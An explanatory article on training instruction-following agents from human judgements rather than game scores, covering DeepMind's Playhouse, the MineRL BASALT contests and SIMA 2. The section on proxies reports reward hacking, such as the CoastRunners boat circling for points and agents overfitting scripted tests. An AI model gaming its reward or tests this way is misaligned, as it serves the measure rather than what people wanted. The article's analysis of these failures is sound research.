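# Training instruction-following agents on human judgements of behaviour instead of game scores

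## What does it mean to train an agent on human judgement instead of a score?

An instruction-following agent is a program that acts in a simulated world and does what a person asks in ordinary language. The best-known game-playing programs, such as those for StarCraft and Dota, learned from a score. Code recorded each win or loss, and training pushed the program towards more wins. Everyday requests have no such score, so researchers have people watch the agent and judge what it did. Much of this work has used a simulated house at the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) or the video game Minecraft.

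### One request, judged by a person and by a program

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives the example instruction "set a cup down near you". Someone watching the agent can see at once whether it did this, but a program needs definitions first. These must settle whether a mug counts as a cup, whether "down" means only the floor or also a table, and whether dropping the cup from head height counts as setting it down. "Near" needs a distance, and the right distance in a small bathroom is probably wrong in a long living room. People can also word the request in many ways and fulfil it in many ways, as Abramson and colleagues point out, while the colour of the cup should make no difference.

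A programmer could settle all that for this one request in an afternoon, but the next request needs new definitions, and even reasonable ones can give the wrong result. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example "Put the ball close to the box". A ball inside the box is as close as it can get, but the speaker most likely wanted it beside the box.

### The vocabulary

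The *agent* is the program that controls the avatar in the room with the cup. At each step it receives an observation and sends back an action. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, each observation consisted of a colour image of 96 by 72 pixels and the other player's words. The agent could move, look around, grab an object, turn or push an object it held, and speak.

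The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action. Here it is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. It assigns a probability π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>≤t</sub>) to each possible action a<sub>t</sub>, given everything the agent has observed so far, o<sub>≤t</sub>. When the cup is in view and within reach, a good policy makes "grab" likely. A *trajectory* is the record of the observations and actions in one attempt. For example, the agent might turn, cross the room, pick up the cup, carry it back and let go. Human raters usually see a trajectory as a video.

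In *reinforcement learning* the agent attempts the task many times, each attempt earns a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. A *programmatic reward* is one that code computes from the game state or the screen. For the cup it might be 1 if an object labelled "cup" rests on a surface within a metre of the agent's avatar, and 0 otherwise. A *scripted test* pairs the same kind of code with a fixed instruction pattern, such as "Put object X next to Y". DeepMind's team used scripted tests to check its agents, but rewarded only a comparison agent for passing them.

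*Behavioural cloning* needs no reward. People carry out requests like the one about the cup, the system records what they saw and did, and the policy learns to copy them. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t}\ln \pi_\theta(a_{n,t}\mid o_{n,\le t}),$$

where B is the number of recorded sequences in a training batch. The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to whatever the human did at each moment. Nothing in the formula depends on where the cup ended up, and a moment of standing still counts for as much as the moment of letting go.

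With a *reward model*, training takes the outcome into account again. People judge trajectories, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions then serve as the reward. In the 2022 experiment the judgements were *progress marks*, which raters made by watching a recording and clicking on moments where the agent moved towards or away from the instructed goal. In our example, picking up the cup would presumably get a positive mark, and grabbing a bowl instead would get a negative one. The second network is needed because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for anyone to watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions.

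The Playhouse agents learned by cloning before they were trained on human judgements. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the first paper in DeepMind's series, explains why. If an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a rater has to watch about a thousand attempts, giving the same verdict each time, before seeing a success. A verdict cannot carry more information about behaviour than its own entropy, which is about 0.011 bits at that success rate, compared with one bit when success and failure are equally common. Asking raters for "better" or "worse" instead of pass or fail eases the problem, but the team still expected long stretches in which raters would see no improvement. Christiano and colleagues did start from untrained agents, but in Atari games and simulated robot tasks, which are much simpler than a house full of objects and a person talking.

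### The Playhouse and Minecraft

DeepMind's Playhouse is a simulated set of adjoining rooms with furniture, containers, toys and household objects that players can pick up and move. The layout changes between sessions. Two players share the house and talk by typed chat. The *setter* gives instructions or asks questions, and the *solver* carries them out or answers. Both players were people in the recordings used for behavioural cloning, and an agent later took over as solver. The setter either chose freely what to ask or worked from a prompt. In an example from *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), the prompt "Ask the other player to bring you something" might lead the setter to write "Hand me the red object from the shelf". The simulator tracks where every object is, so code can check narrow tasks. But DeepMind's team thought a general reward function was infeasible, because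 the possible interactions are too many and too unpredictable, and because whether a request has been satisfied can be a matter of opinion.

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) chose Minecraft for the contest described in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* because its players explore a landscape of blocks, gather materials and build without any single goal. BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. They had noticed that many standard test games reveal the goal through play. In a typical Atari game, an agent that fails to make winning moves gets stuck or dies, so even an agent driven by curiosity alone, with no reward signal, tends to score well. Staying alive in Minecraft reveals far less about what the designers wanted. The four BASALT tasks were to find a cave, to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, to pen a pair of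 animals in a village, and to build a house in the village's style. Each came as a short English description with no reward function.

Some Minecraft tasks can be scored too. MineRL Diamond, a sister competition to BASALT, supplied reward functions for all its tasks. BASALT's tasks are different. According to *BEDD* (2023), which presents a dataset from the BASALT contest, an agent needs human feedback or human data even to identify what the task is.

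### From live feedback to SIMA 2

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced an early version of this idea called TAMER, in which a trainer watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, with no coded reward. In a later TAMER experiment, reported in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013), trainers watched an agent play Tetris and pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's signal and takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future rewards, because an attentive trainer is assumed to have already considered the consequences.

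TAMER assumes that people judge an action the same way regardless of how the agent has been behaving. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this by having online participants train a virtual dog and score its steps from −50 to 50. The same mediocre step earned 9.8 on average if the dog had behaved badly before, and −18.3 if it had been doing all right. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action was better than the agent's current behaviour, and uses it to change the policy directly. They taught a physical robot five behaviours this way, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to Minecraft, where the agent learned from raw pixels.

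COACH learns only while the trainer is giving feedback, which Christiano and colleagues considered infeasible for games that take thousands of hours to learn. They asked people to compare pairs of clips one to two seconds long, fitted a reward model to the choices, and used that model to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. DeepMind trained its Playhouse agents by imitation in 2020 and 2021, then with a reward model in 2022, for which people marked single recordings instead of comparing two. The BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 opened a similar problem to outside teams. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) presented SIMA, an agent that follows short instructions using a keyboard and mouse. The project used the setter-and-solver method and included the Playhouse among more than ten worlds, most of them commercial games.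 *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes SIMA's successor, which runs on a version of Gemini, Google's general AI model. It still trains in the Playhouse, among other worlds, and is tested in Minecraft as an unfamiliar world.

### Three uses of a verdict

Researchers can use a person's judgement that the cup is in the right place in three ways. They can use it as a *training signal*, by training a reward model on it and using that model to train the agent. They can use it as a *measure of success*, by counting it towards a success rate or ranking without changing the agent. Or they can use it for *calibration*, by comparing it with an automatic judge's score for the same trajectory and adjusting that judge until the two mostly agree. The main projects differ in which of these uses they rely on.

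| Project | What trained the agent | Human judgement as the measure | Human judgement as calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playhouse, 2021 | Behavioural cloning, with an extra objective for matching images to words | Live evaluation, in which people instruct the agent and judge the result | None |
| Playhouse, 2022 | Behavioural cloning, then also reinforcement learning on a reward model built from progress marks | Live evaluation, and pass-or-fail ratings of recordings | No separate step |
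| BASALT, 2021 and 2022 | The entrants' own choice of method | Human judgements, which determined the ranking | None |
| SIMA, 2024 | Behavioural cloning, with an extra objective for predicting goal completion | Ratings of videos where no automatic check existed | None |
| SIMA 2, 2025 | Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning on rewards that code can verify | Five ratings per video where no automatic check was practical | Preferences between pairs of trajectories, for tuning a Gemini judge |

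Only the 2022 Playhouse agent was designed to learn from human judgements of behaviour. Its reward model was trained on about 5.1 million marks across about 365,000 episodes.

Although BASALT's full title includes "Learning from Human Feedback", the organisers required human judgement only for ranking the entries. They left the training method open and allowed hand-written rules. When they retrained the leading entries to check them, each could use up to ten hours of live human feedback. The 2021 winners made little use of this, judging by the account of their methods in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The first-placed team, KAIROS, combined hand-engineered routines with a navigation policy cloned from demonstrations and an image classifier. People labelled about 82,000 images for the classifier according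 to what each showed (a cave, water, animals), but did not judge behaviour. Team Obsidian, in second place, used only imitation. NotYourRL, in third, built a reward model, but for lack of time the team generated its preferences with an automatic rule that ranked human clips above agent clips, agent clips above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model brought no visible improvement, and the team left the agent trained on it out of the final entry.

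So none of the three winning agents learned from a person's judgement of its own attempts. Shah and colleagues would still say that all three learned from human feedback, because they use the term for any information about what the designer wants, including demonstrations. The theme of the 2022 contest came closer to using judgement as a training signal. According to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), the contest aimed to encourage fine-tuning large pretrained models from human feedback, and human judgements again decided the ranking.

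Calibration first appears in this line of work in 2020, when DeepMind's team trained evaluation models on the Playroom, the Playhouse's predecessor, and checked that the models' ratings of agents agreed with people's. *SIMA 2* goes further by using Gemini as a *model judge*, a general AI model that scores a trajectory in place of a person. Gemini uses a written rubric to score a video of the trajectory from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The SIMA Team settled the rubric's wording by checking the scores against people's preferences on a small set of trajectories. A reward model like the Playhouse's also stands in for a person, but it learned to score from millions of marks, whereas Gemini was already capable of judging and people's preferences only shaped its instructions. In the team's self-improvement experiments, the agent trained on its own attempts, using Gemini's scores.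 Human judgement influenced that training through the rubric, without anyone having to watch each attempt.

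## Why is a game score or a scripted test not enough?

For some tasks a score is enough. The rules of chess and Go settle who has won, so code can compute the result without error, almost for free, as often as training needs it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained DeepMind's AlphaZero this way. The program began with random moves and played against itself. At the end of each game, code recorded a result z of −1, 0 or +1 for a loss, draw or win. A neural network with parameters θ produced a prediction v of that result and a list **p** of move probabilities, and training minimised

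$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\ln \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the prediction towards the actual result, z. The second pulls the move probabilities towards **π**, the moves favoured by a search that the same network guides, and the third keeps the parameters small. Apart from the rules, z is the only outside information about good play that the network receives. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the finished version played Stockfish 100 times without losing.

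Winning defines success in StarCraft II too, but the result alone gives an agent little guidance on how to win. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained the agent AlphaStar to maximise its win rate, and it finished above 99.8% of ranked human players. It had started by copying human replays, which alone put it above 84% of players, and later training penalised it for drifting from that human-like play. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that an agent has up to 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step and takes thousands of them before learning whether it has won. Without prior knowledge, it would have had almost no chance of finding a successful strategy.

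Even in Go, people might want more than a win. The agent in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) learns from wins and losses, with an optional extra reward for active play. Once the result of a game is hard to reverse, the agent no longer contests every point the way a human player would.

### When the score is a proxy

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would assume the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as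 they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

The score failed here both as a training signal and as a measure of success. OpenAI had used the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents, where a boat that never finished the race scored higher than people who did. Anyone watching would have seen the problem within a lap or two. OpenAI conjectured that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it.

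Shah and colleagues trace such failures to training that treats the reward function as the complete definition of the right behaviour in every possible situation, including ones the designers never considered. They argue that the function is only evidence of what the designers wanted.

Rewarding the agent for finishing the race might well have fixed the problem in CoastRunners. But a reward that matches the real goal exactly is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and can be hard for agents to learn from. According to Booth, Knox and colleagues, experts therefore tend to replace it with a denser reward that they find by trial and error.

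StarCraft II agents have had trouble learning from both the game's result and its score. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the game as a research environment, calls the win, tie or loss "the real reward that we care about". DeepMind's researchers trained some agents on that result and others on the Blizzard score, a running total of a player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings. No agent learned to beat even the easiest built-in opponent. The best agent trained on results lifted its buildings out of the enemy's reach, which often prolonged the game to the 30-minute limit and a tie. Most of those trained on the Blizzard score kept their first workers mining and built nothing else. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports a similar problem: an agent busy raising its score could miss its best chance to attack the enemy base and win.

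In StarCraft, designers can at least check a proxy against the true result, because code can compute both. When an agent is asked to set a cup down nearby, code can't compute a true result to check the proxy against.

### How high is "lifted"?

One of the scripted tests that DeepMind's team wrote for the Playhouse told the agent to lift an object. As *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* points out, the code has to specify exactly how high the object must rise and how much that height should depend on the object. If the threshold is ten centimetres, an agent that knocks a ball into the air might pass without picking it up. With a threshold of one metre, an agent that holds a heavy chair clear of the floor would fail, although someone watching would say it had lifted the chair, probably without thinking about the height.

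Answers to questions are even harder to check with code. The team's example is "what are you looking at right now". If the agent is facing a shelf of toys, "a shelf", "some toys" and "the red train" are all reasonable answers. Code with a list of accepted answers will reject good ones that its author didn't think of. Code that accepts any object in view will pass an agent that names something barely visible in the corner of the screen. A programmer can patch each case after noticing it, and the team found that it had to keep refining its scripted tests.

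### A few tests and everything else people ask

Even if every test were coded perfectly, the tests would cover little of what people ask for. The six scripted tests in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covered going to a place, lifting an object, putting one object next to another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. People in the Playhouse also asked the solver to make a row of yellow fruit and to touch a particular candle with a pillow. Each of those requests would need new code, and the team could not tell whether a test would predict people's judgements until they had built it.

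To see how well cheap measures tracked human judgement, the team compared a set of agents, all variants of its 2021 Playhouse agent with different sizes, training data or architectures. It ranked them by their success rate in live evaluation with people, and again by their performance on scripted tests. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two such rankings agree. With n agents and no ties it is

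$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between agent i's two ranks. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For scripted tests against live evaluation it was 0.64.

If both measures are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.64 means that the agent with the higher scripted-test score in a pair is the one people prefer about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful for weeding out bad agents but weak for deciding whether a small change to training helped. The team found the tests least reliable among agents that were already fairly competent, where most of those decisions arise.

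The other automatic measure was the *log probability* of human actions. The team measured how much probability the agent gave to each action people took in recordings kept out of training. This is the behavioural cloning loss with its sign reversed. The log probability's correlation with live evaluation was only 0.46, or about 66% of pairs on the same assumption.

It does so poorly because, as in cloning, every moment counts equally, and most of a recording consists of doing nothing or of other routine actions. Take an invented recording with 99 routine steps and one grasp that decides whether the task succeeds:

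| | Probability given to each routine step | Probability given to the grasp | Average log probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.081 |
| Agent B | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.105 |

Agent A gets the better score, although at the crucial moment it would reach for the object only one time in twenty. The team gives a similar example of a T-shaped maze, where only the choice at the junction matters but it barely affects the average. The team's stronger agents also bunched together near the highest log probability they could reach, so the measure mostly separated bad agents from the rest.

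Both correlations are imprecise. The reported p-values, 0.003 and 0.045, imply only about 19 agents, which gives 95% intervals of very roughly 0.25 to 0.85 for scripted tests and 0 to 0.75 for log probabilities. We can't tell from these data which of the two is better. Noise in the live evaluation must also lower both correlations somewhat, but it probably doesn't fully explain why they are low, because the team's Standardised Test Suite, in which people rate recorded attempts, had a correlation of 0.81 with the live evaluation.

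A scripted test can also stop predicting how people find an agent once the agent is designed or trained to do well on it. The team notes that someone could hand-design an agent that does well on a manipulation test but cannot speak. Something similar happened when the team trained an agent on rewards from its six scripted tests. The agent did well on the tests but struggled with people.

### Games that give away their goal

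Scores cause a different problem for researchers testing whether a method can learn what people want. They usually hide the game's score from the agent, train it on human feedback, and then use the score to see how much it learned. This works only if the agent couldn't have got a high score without learning from the feedback.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 Atari games without any score. Their only reward was for being surprised:

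$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2 .$$

Here φ turns a screen image x into a shorter list of features, and f is a network that learns to predict the next screen's features from the current screen and the action. The reward is the prediction error, so it is high when the agent cannot yet predict what its action will do. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, a reward of +1 for every moment alive is enough to produce a high score.

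The curious agents still outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the games when they used one kind of feature and 70% when they used another. In Breakout, each brick the ball destroys makes the remaining pattern more complicated and so harder to predict. Losing all its lives returns the agent to a full wall it has seen many times. It therefore keeps the ball in play and scores points as a by-product. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at building worlds in which exploring leads players through the task.

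Shah and colleagues add an example from Hopper, a simulated robot meant to hop forwards. Kostrikov and colleagues gave an agent the same reward at every step, and it reached a score of 1,000, about a third of what an expert gets. In his newsletter summary of the BASALT contest, Shah says this agent learned to stand still. He also warns that researchers often tune their methods' settings using the true score, which can make learning from feedback look easier than it would be on a task without one.

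Random play is a weak baseline, though, and the curious agents failed to beat it in at least a quarter of the games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. So the experiment shows that an unknown part of a score can come from the game itself, not that Atari scores are worthless as evidence. To measure that part, a researcher needs to run a comparison agent with no feedback.

BASALT's organisers set open-ended Minecraft tasks and had people judge the results, because any automatic evaluation could also serve as a reward function. When a reader objected that code could check some sub-tasks, such as finding water, Shah, one of the organisers, agreed. He added that they could have based automatic checks on game data that contestants weren't allowed to use, but they hadn't thought of any tasks suited to this that they liked as much. Their preference for the tasks they chose was therefore part of the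 reason they used human judges.

### How far better code can go

One response to these problems is to write better success code, as *SIMA 2* does. Commercial games usually don't let outside code read the positions of objects, so its code looks for text on the screen, checks pixel colours and records the agent's key presses and mouse movements. If such code counts success as soon as the right text appears, an agent can pass by triggering a message or opening a menu by accident and moving straight on.

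The team changed the evaluations in three ways. Where it makes sense, the text must now stay on screen for several seconds, which favours an agent that stops when it has finished. Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take after completing them. Many more tests now consist of several instructions in a row, each given once the agent has completed the one before, and the agent succeeds only if it completes them all. The new evaluations are much harder, and the original SIMA agent scores lower on them than on the old ones.

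Code that checks whether an agent succeeded can be used for training as well as testing. SIMA 2 learned partly from rewards checked by code, and it roughly doubled the original agent's success rate both on tasks judged by people and on tasks judged automatically. It also had Gemini's general knowledge and a large set of demonstrations, so it is unclear how much the coded rewards contributed. Still, the result is evidence that an agent trained partly on such rewards can be useful to people.

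These repairs make a check stricter without changing what it can detect. The SIMA Team says its coded tasks are restricted to outcomes visible on the screen or in the agent's actions. Requiring text to persist doesn't help if the game displays no text for the event. Such code would also fail on BASALT's waterfall task, because it might detect the water but couldn't check whether the picture is scenic. Even the limit on later actions is only a proxy for whether the agent recognises that it is done, since an agent can stop moving for other reasons.

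Someone also has to write each check before the agent attempts the task, but a player can make up a new request at any moment. When the SIMA Team could not easily write a check, it used human raters instead, with five judging each video because they did not always agree.

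## How are tasks written when no program checks them?

When no code defines success, the agent acts on the wording of the task, and a rater later uses the same wording to judge whether it did what was required. In the Playhouse, people made up instructions as they played. BASALT's organisers wrote a paragraph for each of their four tasks before the contest began. For SIMA 2, Google DeepMind placed people at random points in a game and asked what a player could do from there. People thought up most of SIMA 2's training tasks, but each one also came with code to check it.

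### Instructions made up on the spot

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* explains why DeepMind's team neither recorded people playing freely nor gave them scripts. People playing freely may settle into a few kinds of request, and they skip basics, such as identifying objects, that an agent still has to learn. Scripts avoid this only if researchers can foresee everything worth asking.

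The team instead used prompts such as "Ask the other player to hand you something". Only the setter sees the prompt. In the 2020 recordings, setters took an average of 26 seconds to look around and turn the prompt into a request.

Some setters worked without a prompt, but their requests had to be roughly like those the prompts produce. One told the solver to use any object to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near the clock, "or somewhere near it".

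Many prompts came with a *modifier*, a second line that restricted how the setter could phrase the request. Under some modifiers, setters had to mention colours, shapes or positions, or use negation words such as "not" and "isn't". Another modifier banned the words "bed", "door" and "window". In 2020 the team attached that ban only to the prompt for sending the solver somewhere, presumably because setters kept choosing the same landmarks.

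According to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, modifiers made the setters' language more diverse and got them to describe objects by more than their names. These invented examples, all for the prompt "Ask the other player to lift something", show how that can happen:

| Modifier | A request that fits |
| --- | --- |
| None | Lift the duck |
| Refer to objects by colour | Lift the yellow toy |
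| Use negation words | Lift a toy that isn't on the bed |
| Use shape words | Lift something long |
| Use proximity words | Lift the toy near the door |

An agent that recognises ducks can carry out the first request. The others require the same physical action, but the agent must also tell colours apart, rule objects out or compare distances. Some are also harder to judge, because "long" and "near" have no fixed boundary. Part of the variety that modifiers add therefore comes from requests on which raters can reasonably disagree.

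Setters in the 2020 Playroom used 24 prompts and up to 10 modifiers to produce 320,144 different instructions in 610,608 episodes, about a third of which had a modifier. The team counts each different instruction as a unique task, which overstates the number of tasks because two wordings of the same request count as two. The 2021 Playhouse recordings contain 778,808 different instructions out of somewhat more than a million.

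People also improvised the instructions used in the tests. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the instructions from 162 test scenarios exactly as people typed them. They come from sessions in which the team told setters to give the agent requests it would struggle with. Some contain typing errors, such as "Put the train engine on the wardrode?" Another begins "Hift red color round object", where "Hift" could mean "lift" or "hit", since other setters asked for both.

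Other instructions are vague. "Stand far from me" gives no distance, and "Arrange 3 objects in ascending order rule in living room" doesn't specify what to order the objects by. "Place the object which is used to dry next to sitting object" identifies both objects only by their use, and perhaps means a hairdryer and a chair.

A few tasks may be impossible. One is "Eat two fruits which are in pantry room", because the agent has no action for eating. A rater could accept an agent that picks up two pieces of fruit as if to eat them, or could fail every attempt. "Break the plate on the table?" may also be impossible.

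People do type such things, though a researcher writing a tidy test would have left most of them out. The prompts still limited the range. Even when trying to be difficult, setters asked for a row of objects in 17 of the listed instructions and a tower in seven.

Open wording also lets an agent succeed in a way the speaker didn't intend. In one Playroom recording, the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver, also a person, lifted a blue keyboard that was beside the table. The team describes the task as successful, although the setter had presumably meant the aeroplane. A rater who cared about the setter's intention might have marked it a failure, and such disagreements are one way human judging goes wrong.

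### One paragraph per task

BASALT's organisers had only four tasks to describe, so they could describe each more carefully. The table summarises the descriptions from Shah and colleagues (2021) and lists what is hard to code in each task.

| Task | What the agent had to do | What is hard to code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FindCave | Start on a plain and find a naturally generated cave | Where a hollow in the ground becomes a cave |
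| MakeWaterfall | Start among steep hills with two buckets of water, make a waterfall and photograph it | Whether the picture is "scenic" |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen next to a village house and lead in a pair of animals that could breed | How close counts as "next to" |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a new house in the "same style" as the others, "without damaging the village in any way" | What makes up a style, and what counts as damage |

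These requirements vary a lot in how hard they are to check with code. A program with access to the game's data could count the animals in a pen, and a programmer could choose a maximum distance from the house that few people would dispute. "Scenic" is harder because it depends on taste, and the organisers told contestants that judges would consider how attractive the picture was. "Same style" depends on the village, since Minecraft villages vary with the landscape. The damage clause covers any harm a judge might notice, including kinds that nobody thought to list.

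Minecraft also has no camera. In 2021 the organisers gave the agent a snowball and counted throwing it as taking the photograph. This made the timing of the picture exact and left its quality to the judges. *BEDD* describes a simpler rule, in which the agent ends the episode and its final view is the photograph. The form for the 2022 judges still described throwing a snowball, although one of its questions followed the simpler rule and asked whether the player had ended the video looking at a waterfall it had made.

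People didn't always follow the newer rule. When contractors recorded demonstrations for the 2022 contest, at least one finished a waterfall and then looked at it for three minutes until time ran out. In 67 recordings of the cave task, the player found a cave but kept exploring instead of stopping. An agent that copies such recordings may learn to do the task without learning to signal that it has finished.

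The contractors' instructions were much more detailed than the original paragraphs. For the house, they listed examples of harm: damaging houses or farms, taking animals from existing pens and attacking villagers. They also allowed players to reshape the ground to make room, which a strict reader of "in any way" might have counted as damage. The organisers said they preferred slight deviations from the existing houses to exact copies, as long as the style stayed the same. After building, players had to turn slowly so that the walls and roof were visible, which presumably helps someone judging the house from a video.

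More detail in a task description should help raters agree, because it leaves each of them fewer decisions. The contests offer only weak evidence of this. According to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, judges called 80% of comparisons a draw in 2021 and 27% to 44% in 2022, depending on the task. But the 2022 agents were better, and that year's judges came from a different platform and had to justify their choices, so we can't tell whether clearer wording played any part. The share of draws also doesn't measure how often judges disagreed.

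The judges' reading of the task description decided the ranking, however detailed the description was. Shah and colleagues accepted that judges might overlook something the organisers cared about, or give too much weight to something minor. They didn't consider this a major problem for the contest, because entrants were supposed to optimise for the judges' ratings. In real applications, they added, it would matter whether the ratings reflected real value.

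A fixed description also gives contestants time to write code for much of the task. GoUp, the winning team in 2022, noticed that all four tasks involve walking around, finding a target, and then doing something there. The team wrote scripts for whatever it could specify and trained image detectors for the rest, such as finding animals and places for a fence. Its agent made waterfalls about as often as human experts, but *BEDD* reports that it did much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. Contestants could not prepare this way for a request that a Playhouse setter thought up half a minute earlier.

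### Tasks proposed from inside a game

A training task in *SIMA 2* has three parts: a saved game state where the agent starts, an instruction in words, and a verification function (code that decides whether the agent succeeded). Most of the tasks came from contractors, who started in random game states, explored the surroundings and suggested several things a player could do from there.

Looking around first makes a request more likely to fit the situation. When raters for DeepMind's earlier team judged setters in the Playroom, they failed anyone who asked for a blue teddy bear without first checking that there was one, even if the guess was right.

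The SIMA Team got more tasks by running its verification functions over recordings of human play. Wherever a function registered success, the team paired that moment with a nearby game state. For example, if a player crafts a stone axe four minutes into a recording, a state from shortly before then can become the starting point for the task "Craft a stone axe". For questions, the team paired random screenshots from the recordings with questions and answers that people had suggested.

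Finally, the team removed very hard tasks by keeping only those that a person could complete within a time limit. This filter can also remove tasks that are possible but slow or awkward. In the team's tests, where some limits were as short as three seconds, experienced players often ran out of time because they weren't paying attention at the start, the connection lagged or the menus were fiddly to operate.

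Requiring a verification function probably narrows the range of tasks further. A contractor could suggest making a camp look welcoming, but the team would struggle to write code that checks whether it does. SIMA 2 covers many more worlds than the Playhouse, but its training tasks, unlike some of its tests, leave out requests whose success only a person can recognise. In later experiments the team had Gemini propose the tasks, which raises separate questions about using an AI model in place of people.

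### Requests an agent should question

Removing impossible tasks also removes the cases in which an agent should object or ask. If a person could finish every training task, the agent never earns a reward for replying "There is no fruit in the pantry" or "I can't eat."

The Playhouse data kept such cases, and agents got some credit for asking under the rules for raters. In one example DeepMind gave raters, the setter says to put the ball in the box and the solver asks whether that means the white ball or the red one. Raters were to mark this as positive because the question is relevant. None of the examples shows a solver explaining that a request is impossible.

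The reinforcement learning stage made asking questions less useful. The system recreated a recorded session and replayed the human setter's part while the agent acted freely. If the agent asked "the white or the red one?", the replayed setter couldn't reply and continued as in the original session. So the agent could earn reward for a good question but couldn't learn in this stage how to use the answer.

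*SIMA 2* reports that its agent can ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. This skill more likely comes from Gemini itself, or from the dialogue examples Gemini wrote for the agent's earlier training, than from the filtered tasks.

Shah and colleagues describe a request that no feasibility filter would catch. Alice asks her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she then couldn't pay her rent. The assistant can buy it, but a human assistant would probably point out the problem and ask her to confirm. Shah and colleagues argue that nobody can list all such situations in advance, so an assistant should learn from people when to ask. Their own contest didn't test this, because the organisers chose tasks that people could do and supplied the tools and materials they needed. Human players completed about 95% of the recorded attempts.

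### One task, three wordings

Suppose someone wants an agent to build a house in the village style. The versions below are invented, though the rater's guide is partly based on the instructions and questions in *BEDD*.

| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction | Build yourself a house that fits in with this village. |
| Rater's guide | Pass the attempt if the building has walls, a roof and a way in; if its materials and shape suit the houses around it; and if the player did not damage houses or farms, take animals or attack villagers. Levelling the ground is fine. |
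| Scripted check | Return success if the new blocks enclose a roofed space with a door, if at least 80% of them are of types found in the village's houses, and if every block of the original houses and farms is still in place. |

The instruction works in any village, and a player can type it in a few seconds, but it doesn't give raters a shared definition of success. If the other houses have pitched roofs and the agent builds a flat roof from the right wood, raters may disagree about whether to pass it. They also have to decide whether digging up a grassy bank counts as fitting in.

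The rater's guide settles the question of the bank and lists what raters should look at, but it applies to only one task. Someone would have to write another for the waterfall, and nobody could write one for each of the Playhouse's 778,808 instructions. A guide can also distract raters from their overall impression. A house might meet every condition in the guide and still be ugly, or stand in the middle of the village path.

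BASALT's judges answered eight specific questions about each pair of houses, on things such as location, materials, style and harm. They decided separately which player was better overall, so a judge could prefer the player whose house did worse on most of the questions. Because the judges compared two attempts, the organisers never had to define what counted as a pass, but the winning house could still be bad.

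The scripted check gives the same answer every time, provided that it can read the game's map of blocks. In it, style has become a fraction:

$$s = \frac{\text{new blocks of types found in the village's houses}}{\text{all new blocks}}.$$

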